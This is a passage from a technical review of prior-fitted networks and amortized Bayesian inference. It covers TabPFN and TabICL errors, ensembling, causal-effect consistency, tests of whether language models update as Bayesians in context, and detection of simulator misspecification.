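Bias is harder to remove, as a much simpler predictor shows. It reports the share of positive labels among rows whose feature x is within 0.6 of the query. Suppose x is spread evenly and the true probability of a positive label is x². The correct answer at x = 0 is then zero, but as rows are added, the predictor's answer settles at 0.12, the average of x² between −0.6 and 0.6. It approaches zero only if the window also narrows as the data grow.

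Nagler proves that if a predictor's bias vanishes for a rich variety of true functions, and no single row has much influence, then its prediction must depend only on rows close to the query as the table grows. Attention gives similar rows more weight, but the other rows keep some influence however large the table is, so Nagler doesn't expect a transformer's bias to vanish. The detailed results are for a single layer, though the mechanism is likely to be the same in deeper networks.

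Nagler's simulation with the first TabPFN matched these predictions. It used 500 generated datasets with five features, in which the probability of a positive label followed a sine wave. As the number of rows n grew, the variance fell like 1/n, while the bias decreased until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off above zero. Giving TabPFN only the rows nearest to each query kept the bias falling but slightly increased the variance.

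These results measure how far the network's predictions are from the true probabilities, not from the exact Bayesian prediction, which also has errors on a finite table. They still weaken a natural argument for trusting the network on large tables, which is that its predictions barely change when the data are resampled. Such predictions may have converged to a wrong value.

### Measuring the error on a realistic prior

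Hülskamp and colleagues separate a network's error on real tables into three sources. They measure it as the excess log loss over an imaginary predictor that knows the true label probabilities. In simplified form,

excess loss = prior error + λ × (context error + amortization error)

where λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate. The context error is the cost of having limited data, and even the exact Bayesian prediction pays it. For the coin with a uniform prior, it averages 0.039 nats after ten tosses. The prior error arises because real tasks differ from simulated ones. A coin that tends to repeat its last result, for instance, has no fixed probability of heads, so the coin prior can't describe it. Part of this term can be negative, because networks sometimes do better outside their prior than the prior alone would allow. The amortization error is the only one of the three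 that more or better training reduces.

Measuring how closely a prior-fitted network tracks the exact Bayesian prediction requires computing that prediction, which nobody can do for the priors of TabPFN and TabICL. An MCMC sampler would need the likelihood of a table under each possible causal graph. Most of those graphs contain hidden nodes, whose values the sampler would have to average over, and the number of nodes changes from graph to graph. Converting numbers into categories makes the likelihood jump or drop to zero. TabPFN also sets its class boundaries from the whole simulated table, so the rows aren't independent.

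Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept TabICL's feature generator and replaced the label rule with a small random neural network with four inputs and two hidden layers. This prior draws the label rule independently of the features, so the two predictions that Kobialka and colleagues distinguish are equal. They trained TabICLv2, the current version of TabICL, from scratch on this prior and on a version with Gaussian features, using tables of up to 4,608 rows.

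A reference for each of several hundred test tasks was computed by pooling 24 long MCMC chains. Adding chains beyond about the twelfth hardly changed the result. Unlike the sampler in the 2021 comparison, this sampler had a lower average loss than the network, as a reference should. The difference was small at every context size and largest at the sizes that were rare in training, which were small contexts for one network and large contexts for another.

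The errors were concentrated in a small share of the inputs. With Gaussian features, 10 percent of the inputs accounted for 60 to 66 percent of the total KL divergence at 64 context rows, and for over 80 percent at 1,024 rows or more. These inputs were near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The errors were spread more evenly across tasks, with the worst 10 percent of tasks accounting for at most a third of the total.

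The network also improved more slowly than the exact posterior as the data grew. Its KL divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096 rows. At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction was outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs, and for a network trained mainly on small tables, this rose to two thirds. Some caution is needed near the boundary, because the chains' predictions differ most there.

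A test of average calibration would have missed all of this, because with 64 rows or more, both the network and the reference were almost perfectly calibrated on average.

Hülskamp and colleagues conclude that the deviations occur only on inputs that are rare under the prior, which would make sense because rare inputs contribute little to the training loss. The effect of table size supports this conclusion, as does a test in which they multiplied Gaussian features by 1.5, 2 or 3. This scaling doesn't change the exact target, because the label rule doesn't depend on the feature distribution. The gap between the network and the reference grew with each increase in scale. At 4,096 rows, the gap was larger than the reference's own excess loss over the true probabilities. The explanation is less certain for inputs near a decision boundary, which need not be rare.

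Prior-fitted networks show a similar pattern in ecology. Ecologists estimate what animals eat from chemical traces in their tissues, usually with an MCMC program called MixSIAR. In *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026) trained prior-fitted networks on MixSIAR's model to output the posterior of each diet proportion. On simulated data with MixSIAR's usual settings for measurement and sampling error, the networks were 3 to 4 percent less accurate than MCMC. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true proportion 96 to 97 percent of the time and were 4 to 9 percent wider than those of MCMC. The two methods' posterior means typically differed by about one percentage point, but they differed by more than ten for 2 to 3 percent of proportions.

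The networks took less than a second per fit, compared with 42 to 60 minutes for a long MixSIAR run. They were trained on datasets of up to 1,000 animals. On larger datasets, one network's posteriors were up to 30 percent wider than MCMC's and improved little with the extra data.

### What disagreement between networks reveals

Hülskamp and colleagues had no reference for TabICL's full prior, so they compared networks with one another. They trained small networks on varying numbers of datasets, in groups of four that differed only in random seed and training data. As the number of datasets grew, the estimation error, measured against a network trained on far more data, fell 30- to 50-fold. The fitted exponents were between −0.86 and −1.14, close to the −1 that theory predicts.

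Hülskamp and colleagues counted how often two networks predicted different classes for the same row of a real table. This rate fell quickly up to about 10,000 training datasets, then only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent for TabICLv2 and from 6.7 to 3.7 percent for nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN. The rate also fell slowly as the networks got larger. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced its rate from 7.5 to 5.9 percent.

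Extra data therefore removed most of the estimation error without making the networks agree. Hülskamp and colleagues think the networks still disagree because training runs reach different solutions, which is a form of optimization error, and possibly also because of limits of the architecture.

Averaging the networks' predictions removes the part of the error on which they differ. For any group of networks,

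average error of the networks = error of their averaged prediction + gain from averaging

where error means KL divergence from the exact prediction. Suppose the exact probability of a label is 30 percent. The table gives the errors in nats for three pairs of networks:

| Network A | Network B | Average error | Removed by averaging | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
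| 10% | 20% | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |

The third pair agrees perfectly but has the largest error. Someone without the exact answer could detect only the part of the error that averaging removes. Networks with the same architecture and training prior are likely to share errors. For example, networks that cannot count identical coin tosses would probably all learn much the same compromise forecast. On real tables, disagreement also reflects both errors left by training and the effects of data unlike the prior, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

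Averaging the predictions of several networks still improves them. With 1,000 context rows, ensembles of four or eight small TabICLv2 networks improved the log predictive score on real tables by 1.7 to 3.1 percent over their average member, and an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size. Hülskamp and colleagues then trained eight full-size networks, each for 27.5 percent of the official number of steps. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets in a standard benchmark. On a larger collection, the classification gain stayed at about 0.8 percent after every stage of training, even as the individual networks improved.

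The full-size ensemble had a benchmark rating of 1552, while its members had ratings of 1460 to 1514. The official TabICLv2 was rated 1575, but its lead over the ensemble is within the margin of error. Training the ensemble would take about three times the official computation, but on parallel machines it would finish in 37 percent of the time. Each prediction takes eight times as much computation. Two other methods, which sample different weights around a single solution, usually helped much less. This suggests most of the removable error comes from differences between separate training runs.

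Fortini and colleagues have called it a category error to express a prediction's uncertainty through the network's weights, since the weights contain no information about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues answer that there are two separate uncertainties. Limited data leave even an exact Bayesian uncertain about the task, while imperfect training creates uncertainty about whether the network's output is the Bayesian answer. This distinction seems right, and averaging networks reduces only the second kind.

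### When the exact posterior is itself misleading

In causal inference, a network could match its exact posterior perfectly and still mislead. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies estimates of the average treatment effect, which is how much outcomes would change on average if everyone received a treatment instead of no one. Confounding can distort estimates based on records of past patients. For example, if doctors prescribe a drug mostly to the sickest patients, those who take it may do worse than the others even though it helps them.

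Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the training priors of TabPFN and of two networks built for causal questions. In each dataset, they subtracted the raw difference between treated and untreated groups from the true average effect. The results were concentrated around zero, so strong confounding is unusual under these priors. A posterior based on them can attribute too much of the raw difference to the treatment.

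In flexible models, more data can correct a bad prior too slowly. If the bias shrinks only like n^(−1/4), a hundredfold increase in data makes the credible interval ten times narrower but the bias only about three times smaller, so the interval eventually excludes the true effect. Melnychuk and colleagues show that current networks are at risk of this, but they can't calculate the exact bias in a network's posterior.

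Melnychuk and colleagues' remedy uses the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. For each posterior draw, they compare the predicted outcomes with the actual ones, giving more weight to people who were unlikely to get the treatment they got. They then add the weighted average error to the estimated effect. This requires draws of whole functions, but TabPFN only predicts each point separately. They therefore construct the draws by repeatedly simulating new data, starting from TabPFN's predictions and continuing with a simpler statistical model.

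With this correction, they prove that the posterior approaches the same distribution as an efficient classical estimator, a property known as frequentist consistency. The main condition is that

√n × (error in the propensity score) × (error in the predicted outcomes)

must fall to zero. In simulations with 25 characteristics per person, this quantity fell for nearly every version of the method until there were about 5,000 training rows, and then began to rise. If both errors stopped shrinking, it would grow like √n, so the rise is consistent with a bias that levels off, as in Nagler's experiment. Melnychuk and colleagues see failures of the condition as a limitation of current networks, not of the correction. The theorem therefore doesn't yet guarantee reliable intervals from TabPFN on large datasets.

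### Will prior-fitted networks replace other Bayesian methods?

In a 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues predict that prior-fitted networks "will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction". Two of them were affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. They argue that computing power is growing faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and that synthetic datasets turn computing power into better predictions. Unlike MCMC, a prior-fitted network also works without a likelihood. Their main example is the second version of TabPFN, which did better in five seconds on tables of up to 10,000 rows than any competing method did after four hours of tuning.

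The paper acknowledges that other methods often did better on large datasets. However, TabICLv2 has since been trained on tables of up to 60,000 rows. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear which datasets a given network handles well, and that approximations can be poor even for data that the prior generates. In 2025, it described when and why this happens as an open question, which measurements by Hülskamp and colleagues now partly answer.

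The evidence on speed and average accuracy favours the prediction. But success on real tables is weak evidence that a network tracks its posterior, because benchmarks compare forecasts with actual labels, and a network can score well by generalizing beyond its prior and so departing from the exact Bayesian answer. The paper also responds to the objection that MCMC becomes exact with enough computation, arguing that the networks are simpler to run, accept more kinds of prior and return predictions directly. These advantages don't help an analyst who needs to know whether one important answer is among the few that are badly wrong.

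Parnell and colleagues recommend using the network to explore many models, then confirming the final one with MCMC where the data fit poorly or the conclusions depend on small differences. The evidence supports this approach better than replacing MCMC entirely. MCMC can provide this check for MixSIAR because the model's likelihood is known. Users of TabPFN or TabICL can't run the same check, since no sampler can compute the exact prediction under those models' priors.

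## Do language models update as Bayesians in context?

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given a few words with their translations, it will often translate the next word correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it resembles what a prior-fitted network does with a labelled table. Xie and colleagues proposed that training on text gives the model an implicit prior over tasks, and that its prediction averages over the tasks that fit the examples, weighted by posterior probability. If they are right, a language model performs amortized inference under a prior that no one explicitly specified.

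It is hard to test whether a language model updates as a Bayesian in context because its prior is unknown. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the next toss a 67 percent chance of heads, while one with a Beta(100,100) prior would give it 51 percent. A model whose forecasts don't match the posterior from one assumed prior could therefore still be Bayesian with a different prior.

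Researchers can instead check properties that hold for every prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian makes the same forecast for any order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains the converse, which comes from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Under mild conditions, a predictor that gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability makes Bayesian predictions for some prior.

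### Forecasts that should not drift

A second property of Bayesian forecasts, called the martingale property, is that they stay the same on average when the forecaster adds its own predictions to the data. After 7 heads in ten tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts heads with probability 0.667. If the Bayesian adds an imaginary toss drawn from that forecast, the next forecast is 9/13, or 0.692, after a head (probability 2/3) and 8/13, or 0.615, after a tail (probability 1/3). The weighted average is still 0.667. Imaginary tosses contain no information about the coin, so they can't change the forecast on average, however many the Bayesian adds. A predictor that also starts at 0.667 but would forecast 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail violates the property, because its average forecast rises to 0.70 without any new evidence.

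Violations can matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the forecast drifts, the prediction for a patient depends on how many other patients' results the model generated first.

One study tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one coin experiment, it put 50 tosses in the prompt, had each model generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. It compared the drift in each model's predictions with the range expected from an exact Bayesian. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left it more often over 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a Gaussian, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated a property that exact Bayesian predictions must have. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also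 violated it on invented patient records in which a symptom raised the probability of a disease from 30 to 70 percent.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is sound for exact Bayesian inference, but, as they recognize, long continuations are a harsh test of an approximation. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22 percent chance of going wrong at least once in 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance in 100. The models they tested also date from 2023 or earlier.

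In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, and recorded each model's probabilities for the options at every step. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

A forecast can settle without improving. Llama-3.1-8B answered 78 percent of a set of commonsense questions correctly when asked once, but only 50 percent when Kim and colleagues used the long sequence of answers. Starting the sequence with five ordinary answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 percent. Compared with asking once, this modified sequence about halved the calibration error on one set of questions, left it unchanged on another and nearly doubled it on the commonsense set.

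A predictor can violate the martingale property and still give useful uncertainty estimates. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) built credible regions from long continuations generated by TabPFN, the prior-fitted network for tables. TabPFN appears to violate the property, yet the regions contained the true value about as often as they should.

### Do the updates have the right size?

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested how language models' forecasts of a coin toss change after the models see example tosses. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had been instruction-tuned, but example tosses shifted the forecasts roughly as Bayesian updating would. In one experiment, the coin's probability of heads changed from 75 to 25 percent after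 50 tosses. A Bayesian update that gives older tosses gradually less weight fitted the forecasts better than the standard update.

This modified update satisfies the martingale property, but it depends on the order of the tosses. If each new toss reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 10 percent, the forecast is 0.38 after five heads followed by five tails, and 0.62 after the reverse. The exact forecast for a fixed coin is 0.5 in both cases. A predictor can therefore pass the drift test without being Bayesian about a fixed coin. But discounting old tosses is sensible if the coin might change, so the models may be making a reasonable inference under that assumption.

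*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to the exact answer over 100 coin tosses. Smaller models often kept their forecasts too close to 50 percent. Larger ones distinguished the coins better but often overshot towards 0 or 100 percent. The format mattered too, especially for the smaller models, whose forecasts could differ visibly depending on whether the tosses came one per turn or all in one prompt.

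In another task, the models had to work out which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. Part of their error comes from the test itself, because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the exact answer was calculated from the full distributions. All the models in these newer language-model tests are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, whose errors may differ in size.

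### Departing from the training prior

Researchers can control the prior by training a small transformer themselves. Suppose every coin in training lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7. Under that prior, the exact forecast for heads on the next toss cannot exceed 0.7, even after 90 heads in 100 tosses. A network that forecasts about 0.9 does not match the exact posterior predictive distribution, but its forecast is more useful if the coin is unlike those in training.

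Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers can depart from Bayesian updating in context. Each task was a linear rule with eight hidden weights, and the network predicted outputs from up to 16 examples. The training rules came from a fixed list. The researchers compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictions. One used a prior containing only the rules on the list, and the other used a Gaussian prior over all possible rules, which gives the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard method.

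The exact prediction for the list of training rules gives the lowest training loss. With up to about 64 rules, the network closely matched this prediction and did badly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new rules, though its training loss was higher. Training on more examples per rule brought the network closer to the exact prediction when the number of rules was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above.

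The term "non-Bayesian" in the title applies only relative to the training list, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under the wider prior. The finding still undermines the natural assumption that the training data determine which posterior an amortized network approximates. Network size also matters. A smaller transformer crossed over between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, so a larger network can need a greater variety of rules before it generalizes this way.

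Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how different the training rules were instead of how many there were. Each rule had ten weights, which define a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each network only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on all directions. Networks did equally well on all directions once that angle reached about 120 degrees, or about 135 degrees with noisy examples. An exact Bayesian with the training prior could not do this, because it gives zero probability to every direction outside the training range.

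Directions within 120 degrees make up about 94 percent of all directions in ten dimensions, so the network had to extend its method to only the remaining 6 percent. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where the threshold was also about 120 degrees but the training range covers 75 percent of directions. Hülskamp and colleagues cite both regression studies as cases in which a network generalizes beyond its prior.

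This kind of generalization has limits. Goddard and colleagues note that other researchers saw transformers fail when the inputs came from a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or when the new rules were at right angles to the training ones. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers given unfamiliar mathematical functions tend to fit a kind of function they were trained on. These findings are compatible with the successful tests because the new rules in those tests were still linear, and an unfamiliar direction is a much smaller change than an unfamiliar kind of rule.

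### Near-exact posteriors in small transformers

When the test tasks come from the training distribution, small transformers can match exact Bayesian predictions very closely. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained networks with about 2.7 million parameters on problems where the exact prediction is known. One problem uses a hidden one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After some pairs have been shown, the exact Bayesian prediction for a new input gives equal probability to each unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network couldn't have memorized them. The average KL divergence between the network's predictions and the exact ones was 0.0008 nats.

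In another problem, the network had to track a hidden state that changes over time. Agarwal and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.0001 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, however, a divergence that small implies a distance of at most 0.0074, so one of the two figures must be wrong or use a different definition. On linear regression with three unknown weights, the divergence was 0.034 nats, about 40 times as large as for the secret code.

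Accuracy also depended on details a user might overlook. For the hidden-state problem, the network was trained on sequences of 20 steps. At that length, the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. At 50 steps the error was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the error grew smoothly, which suggests that the network had learned a general method rather than one tied to 20 steps. But another transformer of almost the same size, which they used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits even at 20 steps.

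The task these networks faced was easier than a language model's. Each was trained on one family of problems, as a prior-fitted network is, and in the hidden-state problem the prompt also stated the probabilities that governed the process. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to problems that a Bayesian can solve by updating step by step, and exclude general comparisons between models.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

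Language models receive information about position because word order matters in a sentence. When a prompt contains a set of interchangeable examples, their order shouldn't affect the forecast, but this information can make it do so. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference, but they argue that the resulting error is often small. They split a single ordering's average KL divergence from the exact prediction into the error of the averaged prediction and the part that averaging removes. Hülskamp and colleagues split the error of a group of networks in the same way.

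After 256 binary outcomes, the error for a single ordering was 0.020 bits with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 with Qwen2.5-14B. Averaging over orderings reduced both errors to about a tenth of their size. After that many outcomes, the observed frequency is nearly the same as the Bayesian forecast, so short prompts are a better test. After four outcomes, the 7B model's averaged forecast was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian one and much further from the observed frequency. The match was worse for regression with one input, where the error for a single ordering was 0.77 bits after four examples and still 0.13 after a hundred.

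Chlon and colleagues traced the order dependence to the position information. Small transformers trained without it gave the same forecast for every ordering, to within numerical precision. But removing position information from a language model isn't a general solution. When the researchers reset the positions in a task where the first example had a special meaning, the model's average loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

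Their argument supports using language models for forecasts that someone will average over orderings of the examples, but most users see the answer for only one ordering. Averaging over 16 orderings takes 16 passes through the model, and it can't correct an error that all the orderings share. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 of 1,200 exam questions, and 319 of those were wrong in every ordering. Averaging also doesn't test for drift, because a forecast that doesn't depend on the order of the examples in the prompt can still change when the model adds its own.

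### Language without a reference posterior

The small-transformer studies show that ordinary training can produce nearly exact Bayesian updates for simple problems. They don't provide an error estimate for questions such as whether a new drug will damage the liver, given a set of case reports. Nobody can write down the likelihood of those reports, and experts would disagree about the prior, so there is no exact posterior to compare the model's answer with. Some safety proposals require a predictor over natural-language statements, and most questions put to it would have the same problem.

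The failures may carry over better than the accuracy figures. Longer inputs, irrelevant changes in order and a prior different from the intended one can all affect forecasts about text, and researchers can test for some of these effects without knowing the right answer. For example, Samanta and colleagues presented the same symptoms in the words of patients who exaggerated or played them down, which should not change the urgency of the case. The models tended to shift moderately urgent cases towards the extremes, and they judged urgency less accurately when they took part in the conversation than when they only observed it. In a similar test on social disputes, taking part made them more favourable to the user.

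Drift is also measurable in free-form reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes recording a model's stated probability before and after it reasons or receives evidence, then testing whether the starting value predicts the change. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is entrenching its first answer. A Bayesian's starting probability would not predict the change. But a model that gave every statement 50 percent, whatever the evidence, would pass this test and every test for sensitivity to order or style.

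## What happens when real data differ from the training simulations?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test data that the training simulator produced. Real measurements also contain typing errors, sensor faults and the effects of processes that nobody modelled. These can cause two separate failures, and fixing one often doesn't fix the other.

### Ten weighings and a typing error

Suppose a laboratory weighs an object ten times to estimate how many grams its weight differs from the label. The prior for this difference is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model assumes each reading has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The true difference is 0.5 grams. Nine readings average 0.5, but somebody types the tenth as 50.

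Under this model, the exact posterior is a Gaussian whose mean is the sum of the readings divided by 11. The sum is 54.5, so the mean is 4.95, with a 95 percent interval from 4.36 to 5.55. Without the tenth reading, the mean would be 0.45 and the interval would run from −0.17 to 1.07. The calculation with all ten readings applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the answer is badly wrong because the model is misspecified. The noise it assumes practically never produces a reading of 50.

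Now suppose the laboratory gives the same ten readings to a network trained on simulations from this model. In training, the ten readings were always within a few grams of one another, so the network never learned what to return when one of them is 50. It might return a mean of 12, and a second network trained with a different random seed might return −3. The difference between a network's output and the exact posterior, which is centred on 4.95, is extrapolation error. A third network might happen to return 0.5, which is much closer to the truth than 4.95 is, but its difference from the exact posterior would still be extrapolation error.

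Collecting more data doesn't correct a misspecified model. With 1,000 readings, one in ten of them mistyped, the exact posterior has a mean of 5.44 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) notes that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a wrong likelihood generally doesn't.

A wrong model can also mislead without any extrapolation error. If the balance reads 1 gram too high, ten readings averaging 1.5 grams still resemble the simulated data. The network can then return the exact posterior under that model, whose interval from 0.77 to 1.95 grams excludes the true difference.

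### Why MCMC has only one of these problems

At each step, MCMC evaluates the prior times the likelihood for the observed data. The likelihood of a reading of 50 is tiny, but it can still be calculated from the formula. MCMC uses no training set, so it does not have to extrapolate from one. A chain that has converged returns the posterior centred on 4.95.

*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes such an answer as wrong but interpretable. With enough data, the exact posterior concentrates around the parameter value whose predicted data have the smallest KL divergence from the real data. In the weighing example, that value is 5.45, the average of the good readings and the typing errors.

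The width of the posterior is harder to interpret because, as Jewson explains, under misspecification it no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to another. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being typed as 50, the posterior mean from ten readings varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 4.3 grams, but the posterior's own standard deviation is only 0.30 grams.

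### Measuring the simulation gap

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "simulation gap" for a difference between the training simulator and the process that produces the real data. Schmitt and colleagues measured its effect with a five-parameter psychological model of quick decisions between two options. In this model, evidence accumulates at random until it reaches a threshold, which determines the reaction time. Because the model's likelihood is known, they could compute reference posteriors with the MCMC program Stan.

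They simulated 100 clean datasets and three contaminated versions, in which 10 percent of the reaction times were fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both. For each dataset, they compared 4,000 draws from the network with 4,000 from Stan. Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of draws that is close to zero if both come from the same distribution. The medians were:

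| Reaction times | Distance from the network's posterior to the MCMC posterior |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 |
| 10 percent slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10 percent slow and fast | 1.90 |
| 10 percent fast guesses | 2.66 |

Stan used the same wrong model as the network, so these distances measure only the network's extrapolation error. Fast guesses increased this error about tenfold. The effect of slow responses is less certain, because the distances for individual datasets overlapped considerably with those for clean data.

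In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained the network to infer 20 style parameters from images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Its typical error on these digits was 0.11, but its error on the digits 5 to 9 was between 0.7 and 1.0. They measured this error against the true style parameters, so it doesn't separate the two failures.

More simulations may not reduce extrapolation error. In the time-series experiment by Frazier and colleagues described earlier, extra simulations didn't help when the observed variance was 0.01, because none of them had a variance near that value.

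Frazier and colleagues add that approximate Bayesian computation should be more accurate than the network when the observed summaries are far out in the simulator's tail, because it uses only the simulations closest to the observation. They suggest also training the network on many such simulations. This makes the training specific to one observation, which gives up some of the benefit of amortization, and it can't help if the simulator never produces data close to the observation.

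*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) divides part of a network's error at one observation into estimation error, which depends on how densely the training data cover the region around it, and extrapolation error, which comes from summaries outside the simulator's range. Widening the prior to cover more cases can make the approximation worse, because the network then uses capacity on extreme datasets. When the simulator cannot match some summaries, the paper recommends methods that base the inference on the others. In the time-series example, this could mean leaving out the variance and keeping the two measures of correlation over time.

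### Small changes chosen to mislead

Glöckler, Deistler and Macke reported in 2023 that small changes to the data, if chosen deliberately, can greatly shift an amortized posterior. Schmitt and colleagues regard such attacks as a subtle form of misspecification.

Small errors in the data can move an estimate much further when an attacker chooses their signs than when the signs are random. Suppose an estimate depends on 1,000 measurements, and raising any one of them by 1 moves it by 0.05, up for some and down for others. If every measurement is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and typically move the estimate by 0.016. If an attacker chooses the direction of each error, the effects add up to 0.5, about 30 times as much.

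Glöckler and colleagues proposed training with a penalty on the Fisher information, which here measures how much the network's posterior changes when the data change slightly. The penalty must be moderate, because an exact posterior also changes with the data.

### Can an analyst tell that the data are unfamiliar?

Many of these networks first compress a dataset into a short list of learned summaries. Schmitt and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the summaries of real data and those of fresh simulations. They raise an alarm if this discrepancy is larger than in 95 percent of simulated cases. The method needs no real data during training.

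Kühmichel and colleagues note that any outlier score can serve the same purpose. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point is from the centre after allowing for correlations.

In the reaction-time experiment, the summary distances ranked the four conditions in the same order as the posterior errors did. Schmitt and colleagues therefore describe the distance as a stand-in for posterior error, but it failed as one in their digit experiment. When the network also received the digit's label, unusual styles of familiar digits had a summary distance of 0.17 and a style error of 0.90. The unfamiliar digit 9 had a larger distance, 2.47, but a smaller error, 0.69. An alarm is a good reason to doubt a posterior, but the distance doesn't reliably indicate how large the error is.

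The test is also weaker when there is only one real dataset. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of the early COVID-19 outbreak in Germany, then applied it to time series from simulators that were each missing one part. With a single series, the test detected the problem 99.8 percent of the time when the missing part was the intervention component, 79 percent when it was the component for how cases are observed, and 63 percent when it was a group of carriers. With five series, it detected all three almost every time.

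The real German data passed the test, but Schmitt and colleagues went too far in concluding that the model was well specified for that period. There was only one German series, and more than a third of the time the test would have missed an error as large as the missing carriers.

A large number of summaries also makes it harder for an outlier score based on total distance to detect a shift in one of them. The COVID-19 network used 192. If they follow a standard Gaussian, the squared distance from the centre averages 192 and typically varies by about 20 between ordinary datasets. A shift of four standard deviations in a single summary adds only 16, so the score would often miss it. Schmitt and colleagues found that 40 combinations of the summaries contained 95 percent of their variation, which suggests that far fewer summaries would be enough.

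With too few summaries, the test can miss faults in the model. Schmitt and colleagues also trained networks to infer the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 points. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong noise level. The posteriors still stayed close to the exact ones, probably because this model's posterior depends on the data only through two averages. With four summaries, the test detected the wrong noise level, but the posteriors were less accurate. An analyst may therefore have to choose between a network that reveals faults in the model and one that is less affected by them.

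Tests of this kind cannot detect a fault that leaves the data looking ordinary, so data from the balance that reads 1 gram too high would pass all of them.

### Self-consistency: returning to the exact posterior

For a dataset that raises an alarm, an analyst can fall back on MCMC if the likelihood is available. Another option is to include unlabeled real data in the training, meaning real measurements whose true parameters are unknown. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) introduced this method, which relies on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

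evidence = prior × likelihood ÷ posterior

The evidence is a single number for each dataset, so multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by the exact posterior must give the same result at every parameter value. For the coin with 7 heads in ten tosses, the exact posterior, Beta(8,4), gives 1/1320 at a bias of both r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. The overconfident Beta(80,40) gives about 1/9 at 0.5 and 1/3200 at 0.7. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithm of these results over several parameter values, which is zero for the exact posterior. It can be computed on real tosses because it doesn't require the coin's true bias.

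It requires the likelihood, which many simulators don't provide. Researchers can substitute a neural network that approximates the likelihood, but that network is also trained on simulations and may be just as unreliable on unfamiliar data. The likelihood and posterior networks can therefore agree even when both are wrong.

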